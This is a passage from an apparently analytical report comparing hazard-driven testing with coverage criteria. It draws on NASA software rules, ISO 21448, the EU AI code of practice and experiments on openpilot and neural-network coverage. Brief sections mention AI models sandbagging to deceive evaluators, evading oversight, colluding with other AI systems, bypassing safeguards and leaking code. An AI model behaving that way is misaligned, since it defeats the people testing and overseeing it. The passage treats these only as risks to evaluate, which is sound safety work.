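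A tester can't tell from the graph alone whether such a curve has flattened because few failures remain or because the generator has stopped producing new kinds of tests. A tester who stops at that point may therefore miss failures.

The strongest part of the pattern is its reliance on controls, because a control close to the harm also works against causes that nobody has listed. The hospital's dose check stops an overdose whether it began with a typing error, a misplaced decimal point or a hidden instruction in a scanned letter, as long as the check's data are correct. Six hundred varied overdoses submitted directly to the check are therefore evidence about unlisted causes of H-1 as well as listed ones. This reasoning does not cover the double-strength syrup, which enters after the check, or hazards that have no control.

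### What the move gains and what it costs

The hazard-driven criterion moves the completeness problem to the list of scenarios, except for the part that remains within each scenario. This still helps because people can review and correct the list. A pharmacist can read 20 scenarios in one sitting and object that two patients may share a name. The hospital can dispute whether 1% is an acceptable failure rate for a scenario in which children could die, and set a lower one. After an accident elsewhere, it can add a scenario and run 600 more trials. Nobody can read the assistant's whole input space or notice what is missing from it, and a reader can find very little to dispute in a statement that the tests cover 83% of three-way combinations.

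A hazard list has a smaller advantage over input-space methods that start from a declared set of features, such as Alexander and colleagues' junctions and road users, because outsiders can read and extend those features too. A hazard list also gives a reason why each entry is dangerous and a definition of failure, so someone who knows about hospitals can read and extend it without knowing about test design.

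The drawback is that the hazard-driven criterion creates an incentive to list fewer scenarios, since a shorter list is easier to satisfy. With structural coverage, the program determines how much there is to cover, so a tester cannot reach 100% by forgetting a branch. But if the hospital drops five of its 20 scenarios, the total under the hazard-driven criterion falls from about 12,000 trials to about 8,500. Merging scenarios also lowers the total and is easier to defend. Two causes combined into one scenario need 600 trials between them instead of 1,200, but the loss of detail makes the tests unrepresentative, and no one will notice.

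Leveson describes such pressure when assurance comes after most of the design is complete. Major changes are then so expensive that the aim often becomes to show that the system is safe, and the work turns into a formality. She cites the official report on the British Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, which found that its safety assurance had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for what might make it unsafe. A hospital that adopts the criterion should therefore let someone who does not pay for the trials decide what goes on the list, and should record every scenario that the team removes or merges.

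## What safety standards and AI rules require

NASA's software rules, the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, and the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models all require developers to test for the hazards or risks they have identified. None of the three allows release on the basis of those tests alone, and their other requirements differ.

### NASA's two testing requirements

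NASA's requirements for software projects are in NPR 7150.2D. SWE-192 requires project managers to test every software requirement that traces to a hazardous event, a cause or a mitigation. SWE-219 requires them to reach 100% structural coverage of all safety-critical components, measured by modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Projects must meet both requirements, so NASA requires hazard-driven testing in addition to structural coverage.

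Engineers can usually verify a requirement by test, analysis, demonstration or inspection. NASA's *SWE-192*, the handbook page on the hazard requirement, allows only testing for safety-critical software. This is stricter than the hazard-driven criterion, which needs an exception for hazards that the design has made impossible. If the hospital removed the field for typed weights, a tester following NASA's rule would still have to try every available way to enter a typed weight and confirm that the software rejected each attempt.

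The rule is much weaker on how much testing it requires. SWE-192 sets no failure rate, confidence level or number of trials, so one passing test per requirement can satisfy it. The handbook urges testers to explore each hazard aggressively, under abnormal as well as realistic conditions, but leaves the amount of testing to them. A few well-chosen tests may be enough for the hospital's dose check, which always treats the same order in the same way. But a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one pass is little evidence of how reliably it meets a requirement.

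The handbook also suggests metrics for assurance staff to track. One measures coverage as the proportion of software-related hazards whose software has passed its tests.

The handbook says NASA also wants structural coverage because coverage below 100% can mean that the tests are inadequate, the requirements are incomplete, or the program contains code that implements no requirement. Suppose the dose check has a forgotten branch that skips the limit for patients in a drug trial. Tests derived from the hazard list would all pass because none of them involves a trial patient. A coverage tool would show that no test had run the branch, although it couldn't show that a check was missing from the code altogether.

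Both requirements can also miss code that contributes to an unlisted hazard. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (NASA-STD-8739.8B, 2022) classifies software as safety-critical if, for example, it contributes to a hazard, controls one or limits the damage, and a note says this classification must be traceable to the hazard analysis. The hazard list therefore determines which code needs full coverage. In the hospital, nobody listed the hazard of a drug reaching the wrong patient, as happened to the second Mr. Garcia. If the code that matches orders to patients plays no part in any listed hazard, nobody will classify it as safety-critical, and neither SWE-192 nor SWE-219 will apply to it.

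### One hazard, from analysis to test record

NASA's *SWE-023*, the handbook page on safety-critical software, describes how hazard analysis and testing are done together across three phases of safety review. Its example is the software that unfolds a spacecraft's solar panels. The hazard, cause and test below are invented to complete the example.

In the first phase, analysts write hazard reports that identify what the software must and must not do. It must unfold the panels, since a spacecraft without power is lost, but it must not unfold them while they are still packed inside the rocket. The hospital has a similar pair of hazards in H-2, a missing drug, and H-1, an overdose.

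By the second phase, the analysts have examined the design and looked for gaps in the requirements. The panels could unfold early if, for example, the flight computer restarts and leaves the release mechanism switched on. To address this cause, NASA's example requires the software to put the mechanism in a powered-off state at startup. The software must also carry out its commands in the correct order, within four processor cycles, before it removes the block on deployment.

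Before the third phase, the analysts check that the test plans include enough abnormal situations. A tester might restart the computer at every step of the deployment sequence and measure whether any power reaches the mechanism. The project keeps the procedure, test software, hardware and results under configuration management, so any change to them is recorded. In the third phase, the analysts decide whether the results allow them to close the hazard report.

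A table called a flow-down matrix links the steps in this chain. It maps each safety requirement and hazard control to the software function that implements it, and assurance staff trace each function to a test. A reader can follow the matrix from "panels unfold early" to the test in which the computer restarted, or work back from a failed test to find which hazard it leaves open.

### What assurance staff must confirm

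NASA-STD-8739.8B assigns the checking to software assurance staff. It distinguishes "ensure", which means the staff do the work themselves, from "confirm", which means they check that others have done it adequately and that evidence exists. Their task for SWE-192 is to confirm, so they don't have to repeat the tests. They check that every function in the flow-down matrix leads to a test, that all those tests have run and passed, and that someone from assurance has signed off on the procedures and results.

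For structural coverage, they confirm either that the tests reach 100% of the safety-critical code or that the developers have written a risk assessment explaining why they can't. For example, some code responds only to radiation damage or broken hardware, and testers might not be able to trigger it safely. Projects can also get approval to modify, or "tailor", individual requirements. NASA's coverage rule therefore allows exceptions, but each one leaves a document that a reviewer can challenge.

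The staff also confirm that safety-critical code has a cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code) of 15 or lower, again unless a risk assessment justifies more. The program that runs a language model has few branches, so it could probably meet this limit as easily as the coverage requirement, and the result would reveal just as little about how the model behaves. A less prominent requirement fits AI better. The staff must confirm that the project has tested the values of loaded data, rules and scripts that affect hazardous behavior. NASA wrote this with spacecraft in mind, but an assistant's instructions are a script in this sense, and the model's learned parameters are arguably loaded data.

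When assurance staff analyze the requirements, they are supposed to check the existing list of hazards and also look for new hazards and unexpected ways the software could behave. What they find can start another round of hazard analysis. The handbook doesn't specify how long they should look.

### ISO 21448 and scenarios nobody has listed

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise in a road vehicle even though nothing has broken. For example, a car's camera and software may both work as designed, but its automatic brake fails to react because low sun has washed out the image. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 also covers misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver falling asleep because the car seems to be driving itself.

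The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | An ordinary motorway at noon | An odd situation that the car would handle well |
| **Hazardous** | Low sun that washes out the camera image | A polished tanker that reflects the road, so that the camera sees open road ahead |

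The tanker can only illustrate the idea, of course, since writing it down makes it known.

The manufacturer handles known hazardous scenarios roughly as the hazard-driven criterion prescribes. It identifies the conditions that trigger them, changes the design or restricts where the function may operate, and tests whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For low sun, it might add a radar and test the brake at different sun angles.

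The manufacturer has to show that unknown hazardous scenarios contribute an acceptably small risk. It first sets an acceptance criterion, for example that the car causes no more crashes of a certain type than human drivers do. It then works out how much driving would support the claim that the car meets this criterion, and collects the evidence on the road or in simulations with randomly varied conditions. When it finds a new hazardous scenario, it handles it the same way as the known ones. It has to keep watching for new scenarios after the car goes on sale.

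The hospital could do the same. If it will accept one dangerous order in 100,000 from causes not on its list, the formula used earlier for clean trials gives about 300,000 ordinary orders without such an event to reach 95% confidence. That takes 300 days at 1,000 orders a day. To protect patients in the meantime, doctors and pharmacists could keep writing the real orders while the assistant drafts its own for comparison. The Garcia error would then show up as a drug in the assistant's draft but not in the real orders, even though no listed hazard describes it.

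Unlike the 12,000 trials on the hospital's listed scenarios, these 300,000 orders come from ordinary work and include situations the hospital didn't list. However, the hospital can learn little from them about rare scenarios, which might not occur even once in 300 days, and comparing drafts cannot show how nurses behave once they trust the assistant. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, the hospital also has to restart the count before finishing it.

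ISO 21448 adds a statistical form of input-space coverage to the hazard list, based on a sample of real or simulated driving rather than a count of feature combinations. Structural coverage still applies to manufacturers that also follow ISO 26262, which recommends it for safety-related software.

### How the EU code identifies risks

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced models. Developers can meet those duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

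Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, fix four risks in advance, and every developer who signs the chapter must assess them:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
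- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Developers must also list possible further risks under five headings (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole). They draw on past incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. They then keep the systemic risks, which are those that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. Overdoses in one hospital would be unlikely to qualify, so a hospital can't rely on the model developer's list to include its own hazards.

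To help with the search, the chapter lists 37 possible sources of risk, including the ability to evade human oversight, a tendency to collude with other AI systems, and access to critical infrastructure. A developer could pair each source with each of the five headings and record a decision on all 185 combinations. Its list would then have relative completeness that an outsider could check. Samwald and colleagues require a structured process and a description of it, but not a record of these decisions.

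For each risk, the developer then writes scenarios in which it might occur. These correspond to the causal scenarios of a hazard analysis, and their number and level of detail need only be "appropriate". A developer therefore can't drop cyberattacks from its list, but it can decide whether to write three cyberattack scenarios or 30. The incentive to keep a hazard list short also applies to these scenarios, which create most of the testing work.

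### What each evaluation must include

The chapter sets the same standard of evaluation for all identified risks. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods and include open-ended testing to uncover unexpected behavior. The open-ended testing has no stopping rule, like the discovery-driven pattern that Lee and colleagues propose.

To test a scenario in which criminals use a model to break into a power company, evaluators must get as much out of the model as those criminals could, which might mean retraining it or giving it hacking tools. They must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately performing badly. If the case for release depends on safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code, evaluators must test these against people trying to get around them. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate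 for most evaluations. They give large enough samples and repeated runs as examples of rigor, but don't set a number of trials.

The developer next decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four fixed risks, it must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain how it uses them to judge the risk. For other risks, it may choose different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must leave a safety margin. It may proceed only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

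Tiers let a developer argue that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm, an option the hazard-driven criterion does not provide. The developer then has little need to show that any safeguard works. In the hospital, this would mean showing that the assistant never drafts an overdose, rather than that the dose check stops one. This argument depends heavily on how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to cause the harm, and better tools or prompting can later undermine it even if the model stays the same. Once a model is clearly capable of causing the harm, the argument has to rest on safeguards, and the tests start to resemble hazard-driven ones.

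None of this includes structural or input-space coverage. The chapter's closest provision suggests that developers document how diverse their test environments are and how they differ from the real world. The EU code therefore relies more on a list of risks than NASA does, and apart from the open-ended testing, it has no second criterion that might expose what the list omits.

### When outsiders must evaluate the model

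Developers must have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. "Independent" means the evaluators do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. They must have expertise in the risk and adequate security, and be willing to protect confidential information. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time.

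One of two exemptions lets the developer go without external evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance through a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption addresses a real difficulty, since few people can competently test how useful a model would be for making biological weapons, but it could also become an excuse.

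The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one with regard to the risk in question. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no differences between the models that could materially raise the risk, and must foresee no materially different scenario. The earlier model must have gone through the full process or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025.

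The exemption is reasonable for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. But its condition about scenarios depends on which ones the developer foresees. If the developer has overlooked a scenario, the new model will look similar to the old one in that respect, and the exemption removes the outside review that might have caught the omission.

After release, developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and ordinarily can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. The similarly-safe exemption applies here too. These terms improve the list more than the pre-release evaluations do, because researchers who choose their own questions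 can look for risks the developer never considered.

### The code's legal status in late 2026

The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's obligations by other means. Samwald and colleagues note that adhering to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

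The obligations behind the code became enforceable on August 2, 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and require corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports. For models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

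The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes that the office expected companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its chapters in another way. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. In practice, then, the chapter is a benchmark even for companies that have not signed it.

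Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that developers still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The second objection is slightly overstated for companies that follow the chapter, since they must justify their acceptance criteria, explain to the AI Office how they decided to proceed, and name foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. But Martino Lena is right about stopping, because a developer can meet all these requirements without stating a rule for when it has tested enough.

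### Who writes the list and who permits release

| | Who writes the list | Who can add to it | What release requires beyond tests of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | The project | Assurance staff, whose findings can reopen the hazard analysis | Full coverage of safety-critical code, or a written reason for falling short |
| ISO 21448 | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, from scenarios that appear in testing or in use | Evidence that unknown hazardous scenarios add little risk |
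| EU code | The developer, apart from four fixed risks | The AI Office and its scientific panel can supply information that the developer must take into account | The developer's judgment that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable |

NASA comes closest to letting someone who does not pay for the tests decide what the tests must cover. An engineering authority and a safety authority must agree on which software is safety-critical, and if they can't, the dispute goes up both chains of command. NASA is often the software's customer, so it has its own reasons to want more of the software classified as safety-critical.

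Under the EU code, the equivalent check is mostly inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that developers must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Having different people own a risk and provide assurance about it should make it harder to drop a scenario quietly, although both work for the same employer. The AI Office can send a developer information about a risk, but the chapter requires the developer only to take it into account.

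The chapter does not require developers to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. Before they put it on the market, they write a report that includes their reasons for proceeding and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office thinks a risk is missing, it can ask for more samples, evaluate the model itself and demand corrective measures, but the model may already be in use by then.

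## Experiments that compare hazard-derived tests with other tests

Deriving tests from a hazard analysis takes weeks of expert work, while a computer can generate random tests in minutes. The extra work is easiest to justify if the derived tests reveal dangers that quicker ones would miss. Few experiments have examined this, and the most direct one, from 2018, concerns a driver-assistance system.

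### Guided and random faults in openpilot

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach*, published a method and an open-source tool that turn STPA results into software test cases. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, also generated tests from STPA and added a comparison with random tests.

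They tested openpilot, an open-source program from Comma.ai that controls a car's speed and steering while a human driver supervises. It uses mainly radar to keep its distance from the car in front, and a camera to stay in its lane. Using STPA, they identified three hazards: the car gets too close to the one in front, it brakes to a stop when there is no car in front, or it leaves its lane.

They then worked out when accelerating or braking would be unsafe. They described each situation by its headway (the time the car would need to cover the gap in front at its current speed) and by whether the car was closing that gap. The minimum safe headway was about two to three seconds.

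| Headway | Closing the gap? | What would be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | Accelerating, or failing to brake |
| Too short | No | Neither command |
| Long enough | Yes | Accelerating, or failing to brake |
| Long enough | No | Braking, or failing to accelerate |

These contexts triggered fault injection, which is deliberately feeding a system wrong data to see how it responds. For example, the test software corrupted the car's camera images once the car was closing a short gap. Other faults simulated snow, mud on the lens, radar interference, a vehicle that was not there, and broken speed or steering sensors. For comparison, Rubaiyat and colleagues injected the same faults into the same variables at random times.

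Each method got 5,640 simulated runs, divided equally among five traffic situations, such as a car in front slowing to a halt. A run took about four and a half minutes, so each method needed nearly 18 days of computing. Automatic checkers recorded whether any of the three hazards occurred.

| | Guided by STPA | Random timing |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Runs in which the fault activated | 3,678 (65.2%) | 5,640 (100%) |
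| Runs with a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards as a share of activated faults | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards as a share of all runs | 23.3% | 29.0% |
| Hazards with no warning to the driver | 402 | 877 |

The software injected a guided fault only if the dangerous context that triggered it arose. In 1,962 guided runs, that context never arose, so the software injected no fault. It always injected random faults, because their trigger was a point in time during the run.

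### What "hazard coverage" means in the openpilot results

Rubaiyat and colleagues conclude that guided injection gives better "hazard coverage", which they define as the probability that an activated fault leads to a hazard. This was 35.8% for guided injection and 29.0% for the tests it was compared with. Hazard coverage would ordinarily mean the share of listed hazards that the tests exercised. Guided injection produced all three hazards, so its coverage in that sense was 100%.

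The conditional probability is a fair measure of how well the triggers were chosen, but runs in which nothing happens also use computing time. With the same 18 days of computing, random timing produced 318 more hazards.

The guided method's advantage also depends partly on which faults activated. The ghost vehicle, a fault that seldom caused a hazard under either method, activated in all 620 of its random runs but in only 155 of its guided runs. Weighting each fault type as in the random runs lowers the guided figure from 35.8% to about 31.4%, only slightly better than the random figure of 29.0%.

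Guided injection was probably also at a disadvantage because a guided fault stopped as soon as its trigger condition ended, while a random fault continued until the end of the run and had more time to cause a hazard. This may explain why the radar fault that hides the car in front led to a hazard in 32.5% of random activations but only 8.3% of guided ones. Simulated rain on the camera showed the opposite pattern, with 92.9% for guided faults and 67.5% for random ones. Rubaiyat and colleagues call for more experiments, but giving both kinds of fault the same duration would help more than extra runs of the same design.

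Random timing was better than guided injection at finding hazards that came with no warning, the kind a supervising driver is least able to prevent. It found more than twice as many, and they made up a larger share of activated faults (15.5% against 10.9%). It also produced at least one hazard with 16 of the 17 fault types, compared with 13 for guided injection. The three additional types, fog, brightness and blur, caused one hazard each.

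The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that hazard-derived tests find more danger. They do make it easier to meet the hazard-driven criterion, which requires trials in which a particular causal scenario occurs. For example, a tester who needs 600 trials of a radar fault while the car is closing a short gap can use a trigger to produce them. With random tests, the tester would have to search the runs for cases in which the two coincided.

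Neither method could have revealed a fourth hazard, because the checkers could detect only the three on the list. The camera results also provide little evidence about openpilot itself. Its vision software was not public, so Rubaiyat and colleagues built a small lane detector to replace it, and the simulated weather tested that detector.

### Defect classes for stop signs and railway tracks

In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) apply defect-based testing to machine learning. Engineers using this method start with a list of common software defects, such as division by zero, instead of hazards, and look for inputs that would expose each defect. Sahu and Carlan call a test set good if it exercises the system with problematic inputs, and adequate if it uncovers defects in every identified safety-critical class.

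Their process has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of data quality, and identify the class of defect it addresses.
2. Measure the test data. If they miss the target value, add new data.
3. Check whether the system performs worse on the new data. If so, the new data are revealing defects and are worth keeping.
4. If needed, choose another measure and repeat.

Sahu and Carlan first applied the process to a program that recognizes stop signs. The program missed 3.33% of the signs in the original images. The test data contained no snow, so they added artificial snow to the images, and the share of missed signs rose to 32.6%. They also made small changes to images, calculated to cause errors, and the program detected stop signs that weren't there in 25.82% of cases. Finally, they generated images to produce combinations of neuron activity that the original data lacked. The program missed 98.33%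 of the signs in these images, though such images might never occur on a road.

Their other example was a program that marks the pixels belonging to railway tracks. Sahu and Carlan scored it by how much its markings overlapped with the correct ones, where 100% is a perfect match. Its test images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.71%. When they added artificial fog to the images, the score fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. Random sensor noise reduced it to about 5%. Nearly complete input-space coverage had not exposed either weakness, and it missed the weakness to fog because "fog" was not one of the labels.

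These results show that the added images were difficult. Sahu and Carlan did not compare them with an equal number of images chosen at random or by an experienced engineer, so it is unclear whether the four steps find difficult images better than other methods.

Taken literally, the definition of adequacy requires a test set to uncover defects in every class, so no test set can be adequate for a program that has no defects in one of those classes. The hazard-driven criterion is instead met when the mitigations hold.

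Step 3 has a related weakness, because a test that the system passes today can still be useful. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) made small changes to a set of test images that did not change an image classifier's answers. They then tested 101 deliberately damaged versions of the classifier with both the original and the altered images. The altered images exposed 46 of the damaged versions, and the originals exposed 44. Step 3 would have rejected the altered images, because the undamaged classifier did no worse on them.

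The list of defect classes comes from the available measures of data quality, not from a hazard analysis. Sahu and Carlan admit that developers use the measures for which they have tools or expertise. Safety engineers are then supposed to argue which classes matter for safety. This order is risky because the list may never include a hazard that no tool measures, such as a stop sign hidden behind a parked truck.

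For whatever the tests leave out, they recommend a runtime monitor, a program that runs alongside the system and rejects inputs unlike previous ones. In the stop-sign example, the monitor compared patterns of neuron activity. Among the snowy images it accepted, the share of missed signs was 7.9%, compared with 32.6% without the monitor. It helped less with deliberately altered images, where the rate of false stop signs fell from 25.82% to about 22.5%. These figures exclude the images that the monitor rejected, and a car still has to respond safely when its monitor rejects an image.

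### STPA scenarios for automated vehicles

*Systems Approach to Scenario Generation for Automated Driving System* (Khastgir, 2021) extends STPA with a step that turns its results into test scenarios. In this approach, which Khastgir calls hazard-based testing, testers identify hazards, create scenarios for them, and set a pass criterion for each scenario.

His example is a slow driverless shuttle. In one unsafe control action, the shuttle's path-planning software does not brake for an obstacle ahead. The analyst asks what the planner's internal data would have to show for this to happen. Here the data show a clear path, because the obstacle detector has reported nothing. The detector might be wrong because all the sensor feeds are late by the same amount. A check that compares the feeds would find no problem, because they still agree with one another.

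Each part of this explanation supplies parameters to vary in the tests. The context gives the shuttle's speed and the obstacle's position, and the cause gives the length of the delay and the sensors it affects. The analysis identified 70 unsafe control actions and 250 parameters from 12 control actions, which produced more than 3,000 scenarios.

Those numbers measure the size of the analysis, but Khastgir does not report how many faults the scenarios found or compare them with other tests. He reasonably argues that safety depends on "smart" miles rather than the number of miles driven, but many of the more than 3,000 scenarios could still reveal the same weakness.

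They would also make the hazard-driven criterion slow to satisfy. If each one counted as a separate causal scenario, showing failure rates below 1% in all of them jointly at 95% confidence would take about 1,100 failure-free trials per scenario, or 3.3 million in total. At openpilot's pace of four and a half minutes a run, one computer would need 28 years. A team would have to group the scenarios or run many simulations in parallel.

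*A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions*, also from Warwick, applies the approach to the safety driver who supervises a prototype. In one scenario, the driver brakes too late for a roundabout because they think the automated system is on and will slow the car. They might think this because the display is slow to show the system's status. Testers reproduce this by deliberately delaying the display, which the framework calls a stimulating point. The project has run the resulting scenarios both in simulation and on real roads.

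The framework derives its pass criteria by negating the mistaken belief and the reasons for it, so a test passes if the driver understands that the automation is off. But a driver could understand this and still brake too late. The tester should therefore also check whether the car entered the roundabout too fast, since that is the hazard.

Hazard analysis can also guide the design of a vehicle without producing tests. *WATonoBus* (2023) describes an autonomous shuttle whose developers used fault trees and STPA to assess possible failures and set safety goals for the area where it operates. They also log unusual cases while the shuttle is in service. The shuttle runs daily, including in severe weather, but its performance depends on the whole project and can't show how much the hazard analysis contributed.

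### Whether neuron coverage tracks fault detection

Neuron coverage, the main structural alternative for neural networks, has a much longer experimental record than hazard-derived tests. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it and presented it as a far better measure of thoroughness than code coverage. Neuron coverage is harder to satisfy. When a neuron counted as covered only if its output exceeded 0.75, all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits together covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in each of three networks. But a criterion that is harder to satisfy does not necessarily lead testers to more faults.

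Researchers began to doubt coverage measures within a few years. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported the finding in its title. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tested five measures of structural coverage and found no moderate or strong positive correlation between a test set's coverage and how many adversarial examples it contained. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. For a measure modeled on MC/DC, the correlation across 200 test sets of 1,000 images each was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial examples. Also in 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage could produce less natural inputs and even reduce fault detection.

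Counting failures can mislead, however, because many wrong answers may share one cause. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) therefore grouped misclassified images by their features and treated each group as one fault. To check whether the images in a group shared a cause, it retrained networks on some of them and tested whether the networks improved on the rest. It found between 85 and 187 faults in each of six combinations of network and dataset.

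For one network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between neuron coverage and the number of distinct faults ranged from −0.06 to 0.24 across five test-set sizes, and none of these values was statistically significant. A measure of how varied the images were, which does not use the network's neurons, gave modest correlations between 0.28 and 0.39, all of them significant. The openpilot experiment would have been more informative if it had grouped hazards by cause, since its 1,634 hazards could come from a few weaknesses.

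Some evidence suggests that coverage is a useful supplement. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that coverage-driven test generation was less effective than methods that use the network's gradients, which measure how small changes to an input affect the output. But retraining a network on examples from the gradient methods did not repair the defects that the coverage methods had found. The two approaches seem to find different defects, so a team with the resources for both has a reason to use both.

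Most of these experiments used image classifiers, but Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested neuron coverage on language models ranging from BERT (2018) to Llama-2. They compared text containing errors that made the model give a wrong answer with text containing similar errors that did not. In their example, misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed the model's answer, but misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not.

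Texts that caused wrong answers raised coverage barely more than texts with harmless errors, so nearly all the increase came from the novelty of the text rather than the fault it exposed. One measure counts neurons that the tests push outside the range seen in training. In the group of models that includes Llama-2, harmless errors raised this measure by 21.6 percentage points and errors that caused wrong answers raised it by 22.1. Averaged over the measures and models, the difference was about 0.3%.

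Some measures had no room to improve. With a low activation threshold, the original 5,000 texts already covered 100% of BERT's neurons. Coverage worked better as a measure of variety. It tracked variety correctly in 26 of 33 configurations when Ren and colleagues varied how widely the texts were spread, and in 30 of 33 when they varied the balance of categories. Using coverage to guide test generation increased the number of successful attacks by only a few percent, and Ren and colleagues call the criteria "largely a placebo" for revealing errors.

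Kim and colleagues argue that a newer measure called NLC, which uses the variance of neurons' outputs, cannot be used to decide when to stop testing. Suppose two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 from one neuron, a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so more testing has reduced the coverage. NLC avoids this by excluding any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so no score counts as complete coverage.

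As of late 2026, neuron coverage roughly measures how varied a test set is but is a poor guide to how many faults the set will reveal. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that it can also help detect attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, because these activate neurons differently from normal requests. The hospital couldn't use neuron coverage if its assistant ran on a vendor's model, because it would have no access to the neurons.

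These studies compared neuron coverage with adversarial attacks, harmless noise and measures of variety, so they don't show that hazard-derived tests are better. A hazard-derived test set might have done as badly as neuron coverage. Kim and colleagues note that the field still lacks a comprehensive benchmark of real faults in neural networks. Such a benchmark would allow a direct comparison if it also recorded which faults could lead to harm.

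### Hazard-derived tests of language-model agents

Recent work has applied STPA to language-model agents, but it has concentrated on the hazard analysis rather than on testing. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* examines an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. The paper assumes that a team of testers has tried to defeat the safeguards before deployment, but does not include that testing in its analysis.

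*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used one language model to propose loss scenarios for each unsafe control action, and another to group the scenarios into common types. It describes the results as candidates, not a complete list. The scenarios could be a source of test cases, but someone would still have to specify what the tester does, what counts as the scenario occurring, and what counts as a failure.

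*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to write hazard analyses. The hazards include an unlogged model call and a report emailed with unresolved errors. The paper derives 29 principles from these hazards, each enforced at a specific point in the code. These principles are mitigations, and the hazard-driven criterion would also require testing them. For instance, a tester could plant an error in a report and check whether the tool still sends it.

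There is no well-known experiment like the openpilot one for language-model agents, but the hospital could run one. One team would build 12,000 trials from the 20 listed scenarios, and another would run the assistant on 12,000 randomly chosen ordinary orders. Pharmacists who did not know which team had produced each trial would check it for any harm to the patient, listed or not, and group the failures by cause.

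If a listed scenario arises in one order out of 10,000, the random orders would include it about once, while the hazard-derived trials would include it 600 times. The random orders would do better with the unlisted Garcia error. If the assistant made that mistake once a week, or in one order out of 7,000, the random orders would have an 82% chance of including it at least once, provided the simulated hospital has patients who share a name.

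## Experiments on how many hazards analysts miss

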